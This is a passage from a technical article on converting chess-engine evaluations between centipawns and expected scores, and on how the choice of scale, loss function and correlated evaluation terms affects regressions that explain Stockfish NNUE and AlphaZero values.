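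The new convention gives the two engines' evaluations the same definition, and the Lc0 project presents them as directly comparable. However, the forecasts behind them refer to different sets of games. Leela's strong networks of 2023 predicted about 58 percent draws from the starting position, while Stockfish's latest model gives 98.7 percent draws at an evaluation of 0.00. Leela has settings that adjust its forecasts to players of a given strength, but it uses the raw forecasts by default.

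### Converting a stored evaluation

Researchers often work with evaluations that someone else computed years earlier. The widely used programming library python-chess includes the win-draw-loss formulas of several Stockfish releases in *Source code for chess.engine*. At move 32, these formulas give the following results for a printed score of +1.00.

| Stockfish version | Win probability | Expected score |
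|---|---|---|
| 12 | 41% | 0.70 |
| 14 | 38% | 0.69 |
| 15 | 23% | 0.62 |
| 15.1 | 50% | 0.75 |

Someone who reads a +1.00 from Stockfish 15 by today's convention overestimates the win probability by more than a factor of two. Scores from Stockfish 14.1 also use the old unit, and for a +1.00 from that version, 38 percent is a better guess than 50 percent.

Knowing the Stockfish version is often not enough to convert a score to a win probability. Versions up to 16.1 also require the move number, and newer ones require the material. In the September 2026 model, a score of +0.50 corresponds to a 7.5 percent chance of winning with 58 points of material, but 12 percent on a full board. This information is available if the file stores the full position with each score. Development versions between releases can have their own constants, so the label "a recent Stockfish" is too vague for a dataset.

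Surrogate regressions face a further difficulty. The developers fit the model to scores that Stockfish reported after a search during real games, but Pálsson and Björnsson used evaluations without a search, which can be badly wrong if, say, a queen is about to be captured. The formula converts such a score to a number between 0 and 1, but nobody has checked that positions with a result of 0.38 are won 38 percent of the time. The classical evaluation has the same problem, because the model describes games that the engine played mainly with its network.

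### Mates, tablebase wins and capped scores

When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it prints the number of moves to mate, such as "mate 5", instead of a centipawn value. The python-chess library returns no centipawn value for a mate unless the user supplies a stand-in. With a stand-in of 100,000, a mate in 5 becomes 99,995. A user could also choose 1,000 or 10,000, and the choice affects a regression on centipawns because a few mates with a large stand-in can outweigh thousands of ordinary positions.

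Tablebases, which store the exact result of every position with few pieces, cause a similar problem. Since version 16, Stockfish has shown a forced path to a won tablebase position as 200.00 pawns minus one centipawn for each half-move needed to reach it. Stockfish's documentation gives the example of 199.50, which means the engine can force such a position in 25 moves. The difference between 199.50 and 199.00 is therefore 25 more moves to reach the tablebase win, not half a pawn of advantage.

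On the scale of expected scores, both cases have an obvious value: 1 for the winning side and 0 for the other. python-chess uses these values for mates when it applies Stockfish's models. In its version of Lichess's curve, it instead treats a mate as a score of 11 to 20 pawns, depending on the mate's length, which gives 98.3 to 99.9 percent. It caps ordinary scores at 10 pawns in either direction before converting them, so positions at +10 and +60 both get 97.5 percent. The order is sensible, but the gaps between these percentages come from the programmers' choice of cap and mate scores, not from results in actual games. If a dataset contains only the capped scores, the original ones can't be recovered.

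## How the choice of scale and loss changes the fit

Converting centipawns to expected scores keeps positions in the same order but changes the distances between them, and regressions work with distances. The conversion can therefore change both the weights and R², even when the network, the terms and the positions stay the same. A simple curve shows the effect:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−cp/400)).

Here cp is the evaluation in centipawns and p is the expected score. The curve has the same shape as the Elo rating formula. It is only an illustration, since Stockfish, Leela and Lichess each use their own conversion.

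### What a curve does to piece values

In an even position p is 0.5. An advantage of 100 centipawns raises p by 0.140, one of 300 by 0.349 and one of 900 by 0.494. Pawn, knight and queen values in the ratio 1:3:9 therefore become about 1:2.5:3.5. The queen's figure can't be much higher, because no advantage can raise p by more than 0.5 from an even position.

A set of piece values from 2026 looks compressed in the same way. Tang and colleagues measured how much Stockfish 17's evaluation changed when they removed a piece from a grandmaster position, then divided the median change for each type of piece by the median for a pawn. A knight came out at 3.29 pawns and a bishop at 3.54, which is normal. But a rook was worth only 3.77 and a queen 5.14, compared with the textbook values of 5 and 9.

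These values are based on centipawns rather than probabilities. In Stockfish 17, +1.00 means a 50 percent chance of winning, and the median pawn in the data is worth 147 centipawns for White and 160 for Black. The best model's average error of 65 centipawns is therefore about 0.43 of a typical pawn. The paper reports it as 0.65 pawns because it treats +200 as roughly two extra pawns.

Tang and colleagues suspect that rooks and queens get low values because Stockfish has tied its evaluation to winning chances since version 15.1. They argue that once a side has lost a knight or bishop, further losses change the expected result less and less. That diminishing effect is plausible, but the change of unit can't be the main cause of the low values. VandeVondele made that change in 2022 by dividing every internal score by one constant, which kept the ratios between scores the same.

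In Stockfish 17 the divisor depends on the material, so removing a piece changes it slightly. With the coefficients that Nurnberg published in September 2026, taking a queen off a full board raises the divisor from 283 to 297, which shrinks the displayed score by less than 5 percent. But the queen's value here is more than 40 percent below nine pawns, so most of the compression must already be in the scores that Stockfish computes before converting them for display.

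### How Stockfish's network learns its scores

The training of NNUE offers a likely reason. The network outputs a score s in internal units, but the training code turns s into an expected score before it measures the error:

q(s) = ½ × [1 + σ((s − o)/k) − σ((−s − o)/k)], where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The first σ stands for the chance of winning and the second for the chance of losing. The constants o and k set the position and steepness of the curve. The target is usually a search score passed through a curve of the same form, and the code can also mix in the result of the game. The loss is the average of |target − q|ⁿ. Stockfish's developers used n = 2 for a time, then 2.5.

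An error of several pawns in a winning position adds almost nothing to this loss. In Stockfish's win-draw-loss model, +2.00 corresponds to an expected score of 99.7 percent, so +9.00 can add at most 0.3 percentage points. The training code has its own constants, but its curve also flattens. Training therefore does little to make the network score a lost queen three times as far from zero as a lost knight.

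If this is right, Tang and colleagues' intuition is correct, but the mechanism they propose is wrong. One could check by repeating the removals with an old version of Stockfish that can still use the classical evaluation, in which the piece values are fixed. If a queen came out near nine pawns there, that would suggest the network causes the compression.

### One hundred positions on four scales

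The scale has an even larger effect on R². Take 100 positions, 90 of them close, half at +50 centipawns and half at −50. The other 10 are decided, half at +1000 and half at −1000. Suppose a model predicts the decided positions exactly and predicts zero for the close ones.

In centipawns, the squared distances from the average (zero) add up to 90 × 50² + 10 × 1000² = 10,225,000. The model's squared errors add up to 90 × 50² = 225,000, so R² is 1 − 0.022, or 0.98. On the illustrative curve, ±50 becomes 0.5 ± 0.071 and ±1000 becomes 0.5 ± 0.497. The squared distances now add up to 2.93 and the squared errors to 0.46, so R² is 0.84.

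This model gives no information about 90 percent of the positions. Another model could predict those positions exactly but give ±600 instead of ±1000 for the rest. The table gives R² for these two models, and also includes Lichess's curve and Stockfish's September 2026 model at 58 points of material.

| Scale | Exact on the decided positions, zero on the close ones | Exact on the close positions, ±600 on the decided ones |
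|---|---|---|
| Centipawns | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Illustrative curve | 0.84 | 0.997 |
| Lichess's curve | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Stockfish's expected score | 0.95 | above 0.999 |

The models' ranking in centipawns reverses under each of the expected-score curves. No formula can convert an R² from one scale to another, because the result depends on where the model makes its mistakes. R² in expected score also depends on the choice of curve, and ranges from 0.84 to 0.95 for the model that ignores the close positions.

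The slope of the curve determines how much each position counts. On the illustrative curve, a change of one centipawn changes the output by about 0.0014 near zero, half as much at 300 and about one eightieth as much at 1000. With squared error, a small centipawn error at 1000 therefore counts roughly 6,000 times less than the same error in an even position. If the fit is done in centipawns, both errors count the same. The decided positions then supply nearly all the variance, so a model can reach a high R² by getting them roughly right.

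Other researchers have avoided centipawns for this reason. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tests whether engines give consistent evaluations to positions that should have the same value, such as mirror images. It notes that +200 and −200 are as far apart in centipawns as +200 and +600, although the first pair is a likely win and a likely loss, while the second is two likely wins. On the illustrative curve, the gaps are 0.52 and 0.21. The study therefore converts Stockfish's scores to outcome forecasts before comparing them.

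The figure of less than 50 percent for NNUE comes from a fit on Stockfish's open-ended scale. Part of the shortfall could arise because the network compresses large advantages, which a straight line can't follow. As a rough illustration, suppose that positions with classical scores of ±1, ±3 and ±9 are equally common, and that the network scores them ±1, ±3.29 and ±5.14, as in the piece-removal values. The network's score then depends only on the classical score, but a linear fit reaches an R² of only 0.94. The unexplained 6 percent comes entirely from the shape of the curve. The NNUE fit leaves more than 50 percent unexplained, so in this invented example compression would account for only a small part of the gap.

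### Four ways to set up the regression

Write S for the weighted sum b + w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ. Researchers can connect S to the network's output in four ways.

| Set-up | Model | Errors counted in |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in centipawns | cp ≈ S | Centipawns |
| Linear in expected score | p ≈ S | Expected score |
| Weighted sum with a link function | p ≈ g(S) | Expected score |
| Expected score converted back | 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) ≈ S | Centipawns |

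A model that is linear in expected score is the easiest to interpret, since a weight of 0.14 for a pawn means 14 percentage points. But if a queen has nine times that weight, the predicted score for a side a queen up is 0.5 + 1.26 = 1.76, which is above the maximum of 1. Least squares would avoid such predictions by shrinking the queen's weight, by an amount that depends on how many positions in the sample have an extra queen.

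Converting back to centipawns removes the ceiling but magnifies small differences in expected score near 0 and 1. On the illustrative curve, going from 0.50 to 0.51 is a change of 7 centipawns, while going from 0.98 to 0.99 is a change of 122, which counts about 300 times as much after squaring. An expected score of exactly 1 has no finite centipawn equivalent. So if a network's forecast varies by 0.01 in won positions for reasons unrelated to chess concepts, this set-up counts the variation as a large failure of the concepts to explain the evaluation.

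A link function avoids both problems, because S can take any value and g(S) stays within bounds. The two usual choices, the logistic function σ and tanh, are the same curve on different scales:

tanh(S) = 2σ(2S) − 1.

A logistic fit to expected scores therefore gives the same predictions as a tanh fit to values between −1 and 1, if both use the same kind of loss. The logistic weights are twice as large, but their ratios, and so the piece values, are the same.

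Programmers used link functions long before anyone fitted one to AlphaZero. The forum thread *How do NNUEs self train?* describes a common way to tune a hand-written evaluation, which is to pass its score through a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve such as σ), subtract the output from the game result, and square the difference. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), the source of the knight value of 3.05 and queen value of 9.5 quoted earlier, used the same idea with piece counts and tanh. Its target was the result of self-play games, whereas the later AlphaZero fits used the network's value estimate.

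This history shows that both sides are right in an argument from another thread, *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output*. One participant says that nobody can simply convert the additive parts of Stockfish's evaluation into parts of a probability. Another answers that programmers got those parts from win rates in the first place, by working backwards. Tuning does fit the weights to game results, but the weighted terms are additive only before the curve converts their total into a probability.

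### Weights before the tanh, errors after it

The AlphaZero regression by McGrath and colleagues is a hybrid of this kind. Its loss is the average of |v − tanh(S)|, so the weights apply before the tanh and the errors are measured after it. The weights can therefore give sensible piece values even though the target is bounded.

On the illustrative curve, a pawn would have a weight of 0.288 inside the tanh. If the model overestimates an even position by one pawn, the error is 0.28 on AlphaZero's scale. If it predicts a ten-pawn lead where the value corresponds to nine, the error is 0.005, nearly sixty times smaller.

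This affects which positions determine the queen's weight. In a position where one side is a queen up, raising that weight from seven pawns to nine changes the prediction by only 0.024. With a queen against two rooks, each worth five pawns, it changes the prediction by 0.42, because the material balance moves from −3 to −1, on the steep part of the curve. A few positions of this kind can therefore affect the queen's weight more than many positions where one side is a queen up.

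Sacrifices have the opposite problem. For example, a side may be a queen up but about to be checkmated, with a network value of −0.9. The model predicts +0.99, an error of almost 1.9. But the tanh is so flat at that point that a small change in the queen's weight barely changes the prediction, so the position has little influence on the weights and its large error stays in the residual. In a linear fit with squared error, the same position would strongly influence the queen's weight.

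### Sums that turn into interactions

Suppose an extra knight and a strong attack are each worth 300 centipawns, and together they are worth exactly 600. On the illustrative curve, each adds 0.349 to the expected score by itself, but both together add only 0.469 instead of 0.698. In a regression that is linear in expected score, the attack would appear to be worth much less to a side with an extra knight. Statisticians call this an interaction. Here it comes entirely from the curve, since the two advantages add up in centipawns.

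The usual remedy, adding a term for the product of the two advantages, doesn't work here. The sum of the advantages overstates White's expected score by 0.229 when White has both and understates it by the same amount when Black has both. The product is positive in both cases, so its term shifts the prediction in the same direction each time and can't correct both errors. Correcting them requires either third-degree terms, such as the product multiplied by the sum of the two advantages, or a link function, which needs no extra terms.

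Chess also has real interactions. An attack may need the knight to succeed, or a bishop may be strong only because it pins a queen. A curved scale mixes these with interactions that the curve creates. Spinnato's contributions for individual pieces include both kinds, since they average changes in winning chances over many boards with other pieces missing. On a board where White is already far ahead, even a well-placed white rook adds almost nothing to White's winning chances. Spinnato still had good reasons to move away from centipawns, since unlimited scores and arbitrary numbers for forced mates would distort the averages.

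### Squared and absolute error

A fit also needs a rule for adding up its errors. The best single prediction for a group of positions is the mean of their evaluations under squared error and the median, or middle value, under absolute error. The mean and median agree when the evaluations are spread symmetrically and can differ a lot when they aren't.

According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero's network is trained to minimise the squared error between its value estimate and the game's result, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This choice of loss makes the estimate an expected result. In a position with 60 percent wins, 20 percent draws and 20 percent losses, the best estimate is the mean, 0.4. With absolute error it would be the median, 1, the same value as a certain win.

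McGrath and colleagues don't explain why squared error underestimated the piece weights in their surrogate regression. Unfinished exchanges are one possible reason. They sampled from every position in the chosen games, including those where one side has just captured a knight and the other is about to recapture. In those positions, one side is a knight ahead in the piece count, but a network that accounts for the recapture gives a value near zero.

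Suppose a side is a knight up in ten positions. The network's value is 0.6 in seven of them and 0 in the other three, which are all unfinished exchanges. The mean is 0.42 and the median is 0.6. The table shows the fits with tanh and no constant. R² and the average error also include the same ten positions with the sides reversed, to keep the average value at zero.

| Loss | Predicted value | Knight's weight | Average absolute error | R² |
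|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Absolute error | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

Absolute error recovers the value of a knight that stays on the board, while squared error gives the knight's average value over all ten positions. Whether squared error "underestimates" the weight depends on which value the researcher wants. The fit with the more sensible knight value also has the lower R², so a study that reports both piece values and R² may need two fits, or at least must say which loss produced each number.

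A piece's value is its weight divided by the pawn's, so piece values change less than the weights do. If pawns have the same share of unfinished exchanges and a typical value of 0.2, the knight is worth 3.4 pawns with absolute error and 3.2 with squared error. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* also reports slightly lower piece values with squared error, but its regression had no link function. In a linear fit, equal shares of exchanges would lower both weights by the same factor and leave their ratio unchanged, so something else must have contributed there.

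Unusual pawns may be part of the explanation. Tang and colleagues list both means and medians for their piece-removal data, so the two can be compared directly. Using means instead of medians lowers the value of a knight from 3.29 pawns to 3.06, a bishop from 3.54 to 3.29, a rook from 3.77 to 3.69 and a queen from 5.14 to about 4.9. This is mainly because the pawn's mean value, 162 centipawns, is higher than its median, 154, so every other piece is worth fewer pawns. The mean is higher because a few pawns are worth far more than the rest, perhaps because they shield a king or are about to promote.

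### Outliers

When evaluations are in centipawns, a few extreme scores can dominate a least-squares fit. Tang and colleagues had this problem when training their models, so they replaced squared error with Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. They also changed the target scaling and several other settings. After these changes, the average error of their simplest model fell from 133 to 78 centipawns.

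They credit the new loss and scaling with much of the gain but did not test the changes one at a time. Some improvement was to be expected anyway, because they score their models by average absolute error, which is closer to Huber loss than to squared error.

With Huber loss, the remaining outliers had little effect. In games by Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, 1.6 percent of the piece values were more than five times the standard value, and almost all of these were for pawns. Capping them reduced the best model's error only from 72.7 to 70.2 centipawns.

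On the scale of expected scores, the largest possible error is 1, so a single position among 100,000 can't dominate the fit, whichever loss the researcher picks. The choice between mean and median still affects the weights, as in the example with the ten knights, but the researcher no longer needs the median to keep extremely large values from distorting the fit.

Gobbato, in *Choice of loss function to train a neural network evaluation*, trained engine networks on this scale with squared error and with an exponent of 2.5, and the best ones differed by about 2 Elo points. The exponent seems to matter little for playing strength, but a surrogate regression might still give the two networks different weights.

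We can't choose the best curve by the size of the loss either. In *Sigmoid scale in neural network training question*, Alvin Peng warns Alcides that changing the steepness of the sigmoid also changes how the loss looks. A flatter curve squeezes all expected scores towards one half, so the errors get smaller even if the model is no better. R² partly corrects for this because it divides by the variance, but it still changes with the curve, as the hundred positions show.

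### Matching the scale to the question

Centipawns are the natural choice for testing whether a network's evaluation is a sum of the human terms, because Stockfish's programmers wrote the terms to add up on that scale. Researchers can also compare each fitted weight directly with its value of 1 in the classical evaluation, which is much harder when the weighted sum is inside a tanh.

Expected score is a suitable scale for measuring how well the terms reproduce what the network learned to predict. AlphaZero's output is already a forecast. NNUE's output looks like a traditional evaluation, but its training measures errors in expected score. A regression in centipawns gives great weight to differences between won positions, even though those differences had almost no effect on training.

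A link function seems the best default for a single headline R². It keeps much of both advantages, since the terms still add up and errors count where they affect the result of a game. For NNUE, the curve q(s) from the training code is a better candidate than Lichess's curve, which describes human games. The weights depend on the chosen curve, so a study has to publish the curve's constants with them.

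Pálsson and Björnsson's experiment would be a good test case, since Stockfish 14.1 is open source and its developers list the Leela Chess Zero dataset that the positions came from. Someone could draw 100,000 positions from that dataset, convert their NNUE evaluations to expected scores and refit the thirteen terms through the matching link. If R² rose well above 50 percent, much of the reported difference between the network's evaluations and the fitted ones would lie in positions that one side is already winning. If R² stayed the same or fell, the evaluations would also differ in positions where the result is still open.

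## Why correlated evaluation terms have unstable weights

A better scale would make the R² for Stockfish 14.1 more meaningful, but the weights on its thirteen terms would still need careful interpretation. When two terms rise and fall together, many different pairs of weights predict the network's evaluation almost equally well, and a small change in the data can change which pair fits best. Statisticians call this collinearity. In chess it has three sources: terms share inputs, extra pieces bring other advantages with them, and many terms depend on the stage of the game.

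### Terms that share ingredients

Material and imbalance are the clearest case. Stoesser, in *Stockfish*, a forum thread from 2010, asked how the imbalance function works, and its inventor, Tord Romstad, explained. The usual piece values add up in a straight line, so they can't express the rule that two bishops are worth more than twice one bishop. A second-degree polynomial can. If the pair is worth half a pawn, the extra term is

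0.25 × [B(B − 1) − b(b − 1)],

where B and b are the numbers of white and black bishops. A side with one bishop gets 0 and a side with two gets 0.5. Romstad extended this to a general second-degree polynomial in all the piece counts and tuned its coefficients. If White has two bishops against one, White therefore leads in both material and imbalance.

The distinction between material and imbalance is partly a matter of labelling. *Giraffe* (2015), which presents an engine trained by reinforcement learning, divides Stockfish's evaluation into nine parts and counts the bishop-pair bonus as material. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* lists the bonus under imbalance, as the main example of a bonus for a particular combination of pieces.

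Other terms overlap in less obvious ways. In Stockfish's 2022 code, the rooks term subtracts 55 units when a king traps its own rook in a corner, but only if the rook has three or fewer available squares. The same shortage of squares lowers the mobility term. The threats term adds a small bonus for each square where a side restricts enemy pieces, which is close to measuring the opponent's mobility.

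"Winnable" is the most awkward of the thirteen terms because the program computes it from the sum of the others. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200609-1611* (2020) records the change that created the function by merging several older adjustments for endgames that are hard to win. Debian's copy of Stockfish 12 (2020) and the 2022 code both pass the summed score to this function, so version 14.1, released between them, almost certainly does too. A University of Vermont listing of the middlegame formula also adds "winnable" last, with the running total as its input.

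"Winnable" can depend closely on the other terms, as it does in endings with one bishop each, on opposite colours. If there are pawns on both wings, the 2022 code multiplies the endgame score by (18 + 4k)/64, where k is the stronger side's number of passed pawns. With one passed pawn the factor is 22/64, so a score of +200 falls to 69 and "winnable" is −131, ignoring a separate bonus for complexity. In all such endings where the stronger side has one passed pawn, "winnable" is −0.66 times the sum of the other terms.

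### Extra pieces bring other advantages

Terms with separate definitions can also be correlated because of how chess works. An extra rook adds to both material and mobility. With seven available squares, it adds 30 units to mobility in the middlegame and 122, more than half a pawn, in the endgame. It may also raise threats by attacking something, or put pressure on the enemy king.

The formula for space includes the number of pieces. Stockfish counts a side's safe squares on the four central files, from its second rank to its fourth, and counts a square twice if it lies behind one of the side's own pawns and no enemy piece attacks it. It then multiplies the count by (m − 3)²/16, where m is the number of that side's pieces and pawns, including the king. (Blocked pawns raise the multiplier further.) Suppose both sides have a count of 10, but White has all 16 pieces and pawns and Black has lost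 a knight. White gets 105 units for space and Black gets 90, even though their counts are equal.

Mobility also influences material, because active pieces tend to win material. A player who leads in mobility now may therefore lead in material a few moves later.

### The stage of the game

Scores for one side alone depend most on game phase. For terms such as mobility and space, Sandmann and colleagues relabel Stockfish's separate scores for White and Black as "mine" and "opponent". The two mobility scores tend to fall as pieces leave the board, so they correlate even if neither side has an advantage. Both space scores become zero once the players have exchanged queens.

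Most surrogate regressions use the difference between the two sides, which phase affects less directly. Two differences that both shrink in the endgame need not correlate, since one may favour White and the other Black. But phase can change how strongly they correlate over a whole sample. Suppose two terms average zero and have a correlation of 0.8 in both middlegames and endgames, and half the positions come from each phase. If both terms vary twice as much in middlegames as in endgames, the overall correlation is still 0.8. If one varies twice as much in middlegames and the other twice as much in endgames, it falls to 0.64.

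A table of correlations among the terms would show how serious this instability is. Anyone with an old copy of Stockfish could compute one for a public position set, but neither McGrath and colleagues nor Pálsson and Björnsson give one in their accounts of the value regressions, so the correlations in the examples below are invented.

### How a small change flips a sign

Two terms are enough to show the problem. Let r₁ and r₂ be their correlations with the value estimate and ρ their correlation with each other. If both terms and the value are in standard deviations, the least-squares weights are

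β₁ = (r₁ − ρr₂)/(1 − ρ²) and β₂ = (r₂ − ρr₁)/(1 − ρ²),

and R² = β₁r₁ + β₂r₂. Each numerator subtracts the correlation that the term would have with the value merely by resembling the other term. The denominator is close to zero when the terms are nearly the same, so it magnifies whatever remains.

When ρ = 0.95, r₁ = 0.70 and r₂ = 0.66, the weights are 0.75 and −0.05, and R² is 0.490. If r₂ is 0.68 instead, the weights become 0.55 and 0.15, and R² is 0.492. The first weight falls by about a quarter and the second changes sign, but the fit barely changes. The second weight changes sign at r₂ = ρr₁, which is 0.665 here. Below that point it is negative, even though the second term has a strong positive correlation with the value.

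The data constrain the sum of the two weights, which only moves from 0.70 to 0.71, much more tightly than the difference between them, which falls from 0.80 to 0.40. Estimating the difference requires positions where the two terms differ widely, and there are few of these at ρ = 0.95. When both terms are one standard deviation above average, the two sets of weights predict 0.70 and 0.71. If one term were a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below, they would predict 0.80 and 0.40. But with normally distributed terms, a gap that large would be more than six standard deviations from the average gap, so a sample of 100,000 positions would almost certainly not contain one.

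### Variance inflation

With more than two terms, the standard measure of this problem is the variance inflation factor:

VIFⱼ = 1/(1 − Rⱼ²).

Here Rⱼ² comes from a separate regression that predicts term j from all the other terms, without using the network's value. If the other terms can't predict term j at all, the factor is 1. In the two-term example, Rⱼ² is 0.95², or 0.9025, and the factor is 10.3. The sampling variance of each weight is then 10.3 times what it would be with uncorrelated terms, and the standard error is 3.2 times as large.

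The inflation factor can reveal a dependence that is not apparent from a table of correlations. Suppose twelve uncorrelated terms have equal variance and a thirteenth is a fixed fraction of their sum, as "winnable" nearly is in some endings. The twelve together predict the thirteenth perfectly, so its inflation factor is infinite, even though its correlation with each of them is only 0.29.

### Why 100,000 positions are not enough

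A large sample does reduce the standard error. For a least-squares fit it is roughly

√[(1 − R²) × VIFⱼ / n],

where n is the number of positions. With R² at 0.490, an inflation factor of 10.3 and 100,000 independent positions, the result is 0.007. The weight of −0.05 is then seven standard errors below zero, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.065 to −0.037. A reader would naturally conclude that the network penalises the second term.

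That conclusion depends on the model being right. Suppose the regression omits a concept that adds 0.2 to the value for each standard deviation, and that this concept replaces an equal amount of random variation. It is uncorrelated with the first term and has a correlation of only 0.1 with the second. It raises r₂ by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, from 0.66 to 0.68. The fitted weight of the second term becomes 0.15, although its own effect in the network is still −0.05. Using a million positions would make the estimate of 0.15 more precise but would not move it toward −0.05.

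Omitting a concept could move a correlation by 0.02, but so could a different link function, another version of Stockfish's terms or a different source of positions. Sampling error in r₂ is only about 0.002 here, so two random samples from the same source would hardly ever differ by 0.02. A narrow confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, not for any of these other changes.

People usually read a weight as the change in predicted value when one term rises and all the others stay fixed. Adding a rook without adding any mobility requires the rook to be nearly immobile or to take squares away from other pieces. Such positions exist, but they tend to be cramped or blocked, and a network may value them differently for that reason. In the opposite-bishop endings, the sum of the other terms can't rise while "winnable" stays fixed unless something else about the position changes too.

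McGrath and colleagues describe the same difficulty in testing whether a network uses a concept. In their example, a queen that the opponent can capture stands between its own king and an enemy piece. Moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check, so changing one concept also changes another. They suggest altering the network's internal activations instead, but warn that this could produce activations far from those the network normally processes and make its later computations incoherent.

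### Imbalance in AlphaZero

Even moderate collinearity could explain the small negative weight that imbalance got in the AlphaZero preprint. Suppose material has a correlation of 0.70 with AlphaZero's value and 0.50 with imbalance. By the two-term formula, imbalance gets a negative weight whenever its own correlation with the value is below 0.35. If that correlation is 0.33, the weight is −0.03, even though positions with a better imbalance score have clearly higher values on average. The formula is only a guide because the actual fit had six terms, a tanh and absolute error.

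A simpler explanation is that the imbalance polynomial doesn't describe chess very well. In the thread that Stoesser took part in, Romstad wrote that it never worked as well as he had hoped. In *How much to expect from the well know quadratic imbalance terms*, another engine author, xr_a_y, found that similar terms took very long to tune and gained almost no Elo. Overlap with the piece values could slow the tuning, because the program would have to search among weights that predict almost equally well. Nobody in the discussion established the cause.

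DeepMind could narrow this down by also reporting how strongly imbalance correlates with AlphaZero's value and with material. If the first correlation were close to zero, imbalance would explain little of AlphaZero's value with or without material in the model. If it were clearly positive, the negative weight would come from imbalance's overlap with the other terms.

### When many sets of weights are equally good

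Some evaluation terms overlap exactly. A piece-square table gives each piece a bonus or penalty for the square it stands on. If a programmer adds 10 units to every square in the knight's table and subtracts 10 from the knight's basic value, every evaluation stays the same. A regression with a term for the number of knights and one for each of the 64 squares therefore has infinitely many best-fitting sets of weights. The square terms add up to the number of knights, so Rⱼ² is 1 and the variance inflation factor is infinite.

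These solutions give the same prediction for every possible position, so more data can't distinguish them, and the researcher has to choose one by convention. If the bonuses have to average zero over the 64 squares, the knight might be worth 300. But players put knights on good squares, where the average bonus might be 15. If the bonuses have to average zero over the knights in the sample instead, the knight is worth 315 and every bonus falls by 15. Both conventions give the same total value for a knight on f5 and the same difference between f5 and a1.

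Stockfish's own labels avoid this problem because its material term already combines piece values with piece-square tables. NNUE has a similar path, which, according to *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, sends piece-square values to the output after a single linear layer. Splitting those values into the worth of a piece and the worth of a square would again require a convention.

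An exact overlap is also easy to create by accident. Stockfish gives many concepts as a score for each side and as the difference between the two scores. A regression that includes all three has a redundant term, and some statistics programs drop one without much warning.

### Ridge, lasso, dropping and grouping

Two common remedies add a penalty for large weights. Ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Lasso replaces the squared weights with their absolute values. In both, λ sets the strength of the penalty. The evaluation terms should be measured in standard deviations, because otherwise the result depends on their units.

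The table applies both of these to the two-term example with λ = 0.1. It also shows what happens if the researcher drops the second term or replaces the two terms with their average.

| Method | Weights at r₂ = 0.66 | R² | Weights at r₂ = 0.68 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.75, −0.05 | 0.490 | 0.55, 0.15 | 0.492 |
| Ridge | 0.47, 0.20 | 0.482 | 0.40, 0.27 | 0.489 |
| Lasso | 0.65, 0 | 0.488 | 0.53, 0.13 | 0.490 |
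| Second term dropped | 0.70, none | 0.490 | 0.70, none | 0.490 |
| Average of the two | 0.35 each | 0.474 | 0.35 each | 0.488 |

The second term's weight ranges from −0.05 to 0.35, while R² stays between 0.474 and 0.492. Choosing the method with the highest R² would always mean choosing least squares, which has the least stable weights.

Ridge regression makes the weights steadier by pulling them towards each other, because two medium weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large and one small. This helps prediction, but the weights can be misleading as a description of the network. If the value depended on material alone, ridge would still give some of the weight to mobility.

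Lasso tends to keep one of two highly correlated terms and set the other's weight to zero. The choice becomes more arbitrary as the correlation increases. With ρ at 0.99 and r₁ at 0.70, lasso keeps only the first term if r₂ is 0.69 and only the second if r₂ is 0.71. The network may therefore use a concept even when lasso gives it a weight of zero.

Both chess studies used these penalties, but for their probes and not for the value regressions. Pálsson and Björnsson used ridge and tried ten values of λ between 0.01 and 1,000. McGrath and colleagues used lasso's penalty, and they describe how it can lose information. Suppose a part of the network marks the square where a side can capture the enemy queen. A sparse probe may put weight only on the squares where this happens most often and miss the captures elsewhere, although the network represents them all. (The absolute error in their value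 regression is a different thing from lasso's penalty, though both go by the name L1.)

Dropping a term is simpler, but it changes what the remaining weights measure. Without mobility in the model, the weight of material measures the value of a material lead together with the mobility that usually comes with it. People often want to know this combined value. The textbook value of a rook includes the mobility a rook usually has, and so do the values from the piece-count fits for AlphaZero and NNUE. This may be one reason why their results are so close to the textbook.

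Grouping two terms keeps the information from both but no longer separates their effects. Material and imbalance are natural candidates, since *Giraffe* already treats them as one concept and the classical evaluation gives both a weight of 1. Grouping them lowers R² if the network balances the two parts differently from Stockfish's programmers. A researcher who wants to keep mobility separate could redefine it, for example as mobility per piece, which should overlap less with material. Its weight would then measure the effect of how active the pieces are, regardless of their number.

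Pálsson and Björnsson dropped material and imbalance from their fit of NNUE's evaluation to simple features. They wanted to avoid "interactions between features representing the same thing", which statisticians usually call collinearity. Their example is that imbalance already rewards a bishop pair against a bishop and a knight. With imbalance in the model, the bishop-pair weight would have measured only what NNUE adds to or subtracts from Stockfish's own bonus.

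Dropping the two terms removes the worst overlap, but the piece counts that replaced material also overlap with the bishop pair. Where each side has one or two bishops, the difference in the number of bishops equals the difference between the two bishop-pair features: +1 if only White has the pair, −1 if only Black has it, and 0 otherwise. The regression can't separate the value of a bishop from the bonus for the pair using these positions. It needs positions where at least one side has no bishops left, which are more common late in the game. The weight of the bishop pair therefore depends heavily on a comparison with endgames, where both a bishop and the pair may have different values.

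## Ways to divide explained variance among correlated terms

The weights of two correlated terms can shift a great deal while R² barely changes, so an alternative to comparing weights is to divide R² itself among the terms. If the terms are uncorrelated, each term's share is its squared standardised weight, and the shares add up to R². For correlated terms, statisticians have proposed several rules, which can give very different results.

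Suppose material and mobility, both in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.8. Their weights are 0.6 and 0.2, and the network's value has a variance of 1. (All these numbers are invented.) The variance splits into

0.6² + 0.2² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 + residual = 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.192 + 0.408.

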